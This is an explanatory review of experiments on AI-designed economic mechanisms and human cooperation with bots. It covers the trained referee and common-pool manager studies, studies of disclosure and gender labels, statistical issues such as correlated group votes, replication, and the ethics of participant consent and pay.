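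The common-pool ratings reveal a problem with using simulation to train a mechanism on approval, although training on approval, as the team did with HCRM, seems to avoid the decision. The virtual players in this study receive only numbers for the offers, the returns and the size of the pool. A network that predicted ratings from the same numbers could learn that people dislike being excluded, but not that they dislike being excluded without knowing why. Training a mechanism on those predictions would therefore not reward it for being easy to explain.

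The way the team found the simple rule suggests a different approach, which is to search only among rules that can be explained to players. The team considered only rules with one adjustable number, an exponent, and chose its value to maximize total earnings, the same goal they had given the agent. This restriction lowered earnings slightly, but in this game the result was also more equal and better liked, even though the team had not selected the exponent for equality or approval. They still needed the agent, because they got the idea of varying equality with the size of the pool from studying its policy.

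In the network simulation, the researchers could closely match their planner's results with a simple mixture, but other problems may not have a short rule that comes close. People would then have to decide how much income to give up for a policy they can understand. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected about what a planner should take into account, and combining their answers with a voting rule such as the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. They add that what people say they want may not match what they reveal through their behaviour.

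## How far do the results reach beyond anonymous, paid online games?

Players in the investment game voted for a referee without knowing what either one was, or that a neural network was dividing the fund. Their votes therefore show which results they liked, not whether they would accept a machine as referee. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players who knew might have preferred a human referee simply for being human. They also point out that people often trust software when a task seems too complex for a person, so disclosure could shift the votes either way.

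In the common-pool game, Koster and colleagues called the mechanism a "manager" and did not mention a computer in the descriptions they gave players. The questions in the Coins study used the neutral word "co-player". At least one participant thought the partner was software and wanted to erase its code, but others may have imagined a person.

### Partners labelled as machines

To measure the effect of disclosing that a partner is a bot, researchers have to vary what people believe about the partner separately from how it behaves. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues did this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, after receiving either true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate,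 but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. Experience did not remove participants' bias against a known bot, even while it was cooperating with them.

People might cooperate less with a machine because they don't trust it, or because they feel free to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) compared these explanations using nine experiments with several economic games. Participants predicted the other player's choice and made their own. They expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but were less willing to cooperate with the AI in return.

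In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) used the same method with 402 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Each player scored 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator scored 100. In the last eight rounds, the screen described the partner as a human or a bot and gave its gender.

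| Partner's gender label | Cooperation with "humans" | Cooperation with "bots" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| All | 50.7% | 47.8% |

The overall difference between humans and bots was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The 7-point difference for female partners had a p-value of 0.038, which is weak evidence because the researchers compared four labels.

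The difference is clearer in participants' predictions. When participants defected, they expected the partner to cooperate 29.9 per cent of the time if it was a "human" and 41.1 per cent of the time if it was a "bot" (p < 0.00001). Together with the cooperation rates, these figures imply that participants knowingly exploited a partner in about 15 per cent of rounds with humans and 21 per cent with bots.

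Both labels were false. The software chose every partner's move at random, so all partners behaved alike on average. It also added waits of one to five seconds between rounds to make the supposedly human partners more believable. But anyone who guessed that these partners were not real people had less reason to treat them differently from the bots, which would make the measured differences too small.

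Bazazi and colleagues suggest that giving the bots a gender made them seem more human, which might explain why overall cooperation fell less than in earlier studies. Their data could provide a first check, because participants always began with one human and one bot that had no gender label. However, a difference between those two rounds and later ones could also reflect inexperience.

The effect of disclosure also depends on how a partner behaves and how long people deal with it. In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's trust game, the AI label reduced trust only when the other player was described as cold. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, whose bots ran on a language model, people did not favour the bots when their identity was hidden. Disclosure at first made people less likely to choose a bot, but over time it made them more likely to, because they could learn that bots as a group were more trustworthy.

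These results apply most directly to co-players. Taking coins from a program in the Coins game hurts nobody, but some participants felt guilty about it. McKee and colleagues note that this guilt conflicts with the finding that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI, though both could be true if people exploit a machine and regret it afterwards. The Coins study had no human partners, so it cannot show whether participants would have treated a person better.

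A free-rider in the investment game takes money from three other people, so free-riding would still do harm if players knew the referee was a machine. But knowing this could change how they interpret a low payout or how they vote. Researchers could test this by telling only half of the groups who or what the referees are.

### Cause and effect inside the game

The experiments can show cause and effect more clearly than most evidence about economic policy. Countries with different tax systems also differ in wealth, history and much else, so it is hard to know which differences the taxes caused. In the common-pool study, the software assigned groups to mechanisms at random. If groups under one mechanism earn more, and the difference is too large to be luck, the mechanism is the cause.

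The investment game assigned wealth at random, so the rich player was on average no more skilled or ambitious than the others. Differences in how rich and poor players behaved therefore came from their positions in the game. Because players kept their earnings, a generous choice cost them money, which it would not in a survey.

Large samples let researchers detect small differences. The trained referee won 54.5 per cent of 1,744 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a lead that would have been indistinguishable from chance with 100 votes. Koster and colleagues also set the number of participants in advance, so they could not stop collecting votes once the result looked good.

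These strengths support conclusions about how a mechanism affected these players in this game. Whether it would have the same effect elsewhere depends on how the people and the situation differ.

### Who played, and for how much

Both mechanism studies recruited only in the UK and the USA. Koster and colleagues collected no demographic data, so they cannot tell whether their mechanism works better for some age groups or for one gender. McKee and colleagues accepted only US residents who had completed at least 20 studies on the recruitment website and had an approval rating of at least 95 per cent. People with that record are used to following instructions and doing small paid tasks, which probably makes the data cleaner but the sample less typical.

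How people treat machines can depend on their nationality. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared participants in Japan and the United States. The Americans exploited cooperative AI agents more than cooperative humans, while the Japanese participants treated the two much more alike. An agent that relies on people to reciprocate its cooperation could therefore do well in one country and badly in another.

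The stakes were small. In the common-pool game, each coin was worth 0.8 pence. A player who took a fair share from a full pool earned about 11 pence a round, and one who kept all 50 flowers of the first offer gained 40 pence. People can afford to be generous, or to punish unfairness, when it costs them pennies. A rich person facing a real tax would have more reason to study the rule, hire an adviser or leave.

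Assigning wealth at random helps to establish causes but makes the game less realistic. The rich player in the investment game did nothing to earn the larger endowment. People may accept redistribution of money received by chance more readily than redistribution of money they worked for, so a referee that returns less to the rich player could lose votes if players first had to earn their coins.

Game length also limits how far the results reach. The common-pool games in the main comparisons lasted 40 rounds. In simulations with virtual players, games lasted an average of 271 rounds under the trained agent, 105 under proportional shares and 32 under equal shares. Game length under the agent varied widely, with a standard deviation of 251 rounds. Nobody has observed people playing under the agent for as long as the simulated average.

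Players also could not talk, make agreements or punish each other. Koster and colleagues left out these options to find out whether a mechanism could sustain cooperation by itself. But the best-known research on shared resources, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, examines how communities organise themselves to look after those resources. A fishing village that already has meetings and penalties may have less to gain from a trained manager. The manager could even do harm if it led people to stop enforcing their own rules.

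Groups of four give each person unusual influence. If an investment game with equal sharing had 16 players instead of four and the same multiplier, players would get back only 0.1 of every coin they give, instead of 0.4, so they would be more tempted to free-ride. The rich player's leverage over the referee also depends on group size, and a single rich resident in a town of thousands would have much less.

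A field test could address several of these limits. Koster and colleagues suggest looking for settings where data already exist and experimenting is safe, such as queues in an amusement park or incentives for contributing to an online community. People there would have their own reasons for being there, and many would return.

### When a player leaves

In the common-pool study, the researchers discarded every game in which a player dropped out, about 10 per cent of the total. If players leave independently of one another, losing 10 per cent of four-player games means that only about 2.6 per cent of players left. At the same departure rate, groups of 16 would lose about a third of their games.

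Discarding games can also bias a comparison. If players who receive nothing for many rounds get bored and leave, the discarded games would be the ones in which the mechanism excluded people, and the remaining games would make it look more inclusive than it was. Proportional shares excluded people for the longest time, so this bias could have made that rule look better and the agent's advantage look smaller. Koster and colleagues give only the overall figure, but dropout rates for each mechanism would show whether there was a problem.

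### Why four votes are not four observations

The four members of a group live through the same rounds. If one player happens to free-ride stubbornly while the first referee is in charge, the fund shrinks and all four may vote for the second. Their votes then mostly reflect the same chance event rather than four separate judgments of the referees.

If 100 groups of four each vote as a bloc, the researchers have 400 votes but only 100 independent pieces of information. If both referees are equally popular, the standard error of the vote share (its typical distance from 50 per cent by chance) is 5 points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 independent votes. A result of 55 per cent would then be ordinary, but it would be statistically significant in a test that treated all 400 votes as independent.

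Most groups fall between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between the votes of two members of the same group, the number of independent votes to which *N* real ones are equivalent is roughly

*N* / (1 + 3*ρ*)

If votes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, 400 votes give as much information as 250 independent ones. The correlation can also be negative, for instance when a referee takes from the rich player and this pleases the other three. In that case, 400 votes give more information than 400 independent ones.

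Koster and colleagues used a permutation test, which avoids having to estimate the correlation. If the two referees were equally popular, a group that voted 3 to 1 for the trained referee would have been just as likely to vote 3 to 1 for its rival. They therefore reversed all four votes in randomly chosen groups, added up the votes, and repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the trained referee received at least as many votes as it did in the experiment.

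The correction could have mattered in the comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule. If the members of each of the 436 groups had voted the same way, a share of 54.5 per cent would have had a p-value of about 0.03. The permutation test gave a p-value below 0.001, so members evidently disagreed often enough for their votes to provide separate information.

The other studies face a similar problem. For earnings and inequality in the common-pool game, Koster and colleagues counted each group as one observation. They say they averaged the players' ratings across participants, but are less clear about whether they treated the four ratings from a group as independent. If they did, their p-values for those ratings may be too small. In Coins, the same person judged several partners, and McKee and colleagues used statistical models that allow for some participants giving higher ratings than others.

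Bazazi and colleagues appear to have treated 3,216 choices as independent, although only 402 people made them. This probably made their test too cautious for the overall comparison of human and bot partners. Every participant met both kinds of partner, so a generally cooperative person raised both cooperation rates equally.

### What other teams have repeated

Separate research teams have found that agents trained only with copies of themselves in one kitchen make poor partners for people in Overcooked. The teams agree less about which remedy is best. Fictitious Co-Play performed best when Strouse and colleagues introduced it, but newer methods beat it in tests by Jha and colleagues. Researchers usually compare older methods with a new one of their own, which they know best, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

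Shirado and Christakis, and later McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, showed that software can raise cooperation in a network by changing who is connected to whom. Both results support the general approach, but neither team retested the other's policy under the same conditions.

Several teams have studied warmth, but they used different tasks and did not all find that it matters more than competence. The evidence that people prefer less competent partners is much narrower, coming from two of the three Coins studies by McKee and colleagues.

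The mechanism-design results depend most heavily on one laboratory. Raphael Koster and Jan Balaguer worked on Democratic AI, *The Good Shepherd*, *HCMD-zero* and the common-pool study, so these studies don't independently confirm one another. They do include useful repetitions with new participants, such as three separate experiments on the common-pool game in which groups earned more under trained agents than under proportional sharing. But an outside team might choose different instructions, another recruitment website or stronger rival rules, and any of these could change the result.

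Two of the studies offered as evidence that people exploit machines also share an author, Jurgis Karpus, who led the 2021 study and co-wrote the gender study with two others. *In bot we trust?* (2023), by Upadhyaya and Galizzi, provides some independent support, because it also found that people were more willing to exploit a cooperative bot than a cooperative person.

Outsiders can check much of the published analysis. Koster and colleagues released the human data from the investment game and code that recreates the main figures. For the common-pool game, the team released the data and the code for its plots and statistics. Bazazi and colleagues also published their data and code, and they registered their plan in advance, so readers can see whether they changed their hypotheses after seeing the results.

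To repeat an experiment, another laboratory would need the trained network, or would have to train a new one from the settings in the article and hope that it learned the same policy. It would also have to pay for hundreds of new groups. The simple rule from the common-pool game is much easier to retest because anyone can program it from a one-line formula.

### Consent, pay and review

Research with people also requires ethical safeguards, which AI researchers often fail to report. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, examined papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. About 9 per cent had collected new data from people. The table shows how many of those reported three basic practices.

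| Practice reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethical review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Informed consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

A language model classified the papers, and McKee calls the assessment exploratory. The figures also cover only what researchers reported, and some may have obtained consent without saying so. Many psychology journals, by contrast, refuse to publish studies that do not disclose such practices.

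The main experiments do better than this average. Both mechanism studies and the Coins study report ethical review, informed consent and payment. However, the reviewing body was DeepMind's own Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, although outside academics chair and staff it. McKee and colleagues also obtained approval from Princeton University's review board for the Coins study.

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that reviewers should have no part in the research and no financial interest in its results. Outside academics can meet that standard, but a committee's independence also depends on who appoints its members and whether it can stop a project the company wants. The articles on the two mechanism studies cover neither point. McKee warns that commercial interests can conflict with those of participants, who have far less money and legal knowledge than a technology company.

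Pay is less of a concern here. McKee cites research that found median earnings of only $2 an hour on one popular platform, and recommends paying a living wage. Participants in the common-pool game earned about £15 an hour. In the first Coins study, the base payment and average bonus come to almost $27 an hour. But averages can hide unequal treatment. In the investment game, three of the four players usually received smaller endowments for the same half-hour of work, purely by chance. A guaranteed base payment limits this unfairness but does not remove it.

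McKee also says that people should be able to leave at any time and still be paid for the time they have spent. This is harder in group experiments, where participants may feel obliged to stay because leaving can spoil the game for three strangers. The instructions should therefore make clear that nobody will lose money if someone leaves.

Consent is the most difficult issue for these experiments because it again depends on what researchers disclose. Some people do not want to help develop AI, and McKee argues that researchers should tell participants what kind of system their data will help to build. This applies directly to people whose recorded play is used to train virtual players. He also says researchers need a good reason to deceive participants and should tell them the truth as soon as data collection ends.

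Researchers can respect these principles without revealing which referee is the machine. Before play begins, they could tell everyone that a computer program may control one or both referees and that the study will help develop such programs. Medical researchers similarly tell trial patients that they may receive a placebo. Anyone who objects could then decline to play, and the remaining players could still judge each referee by what it did.
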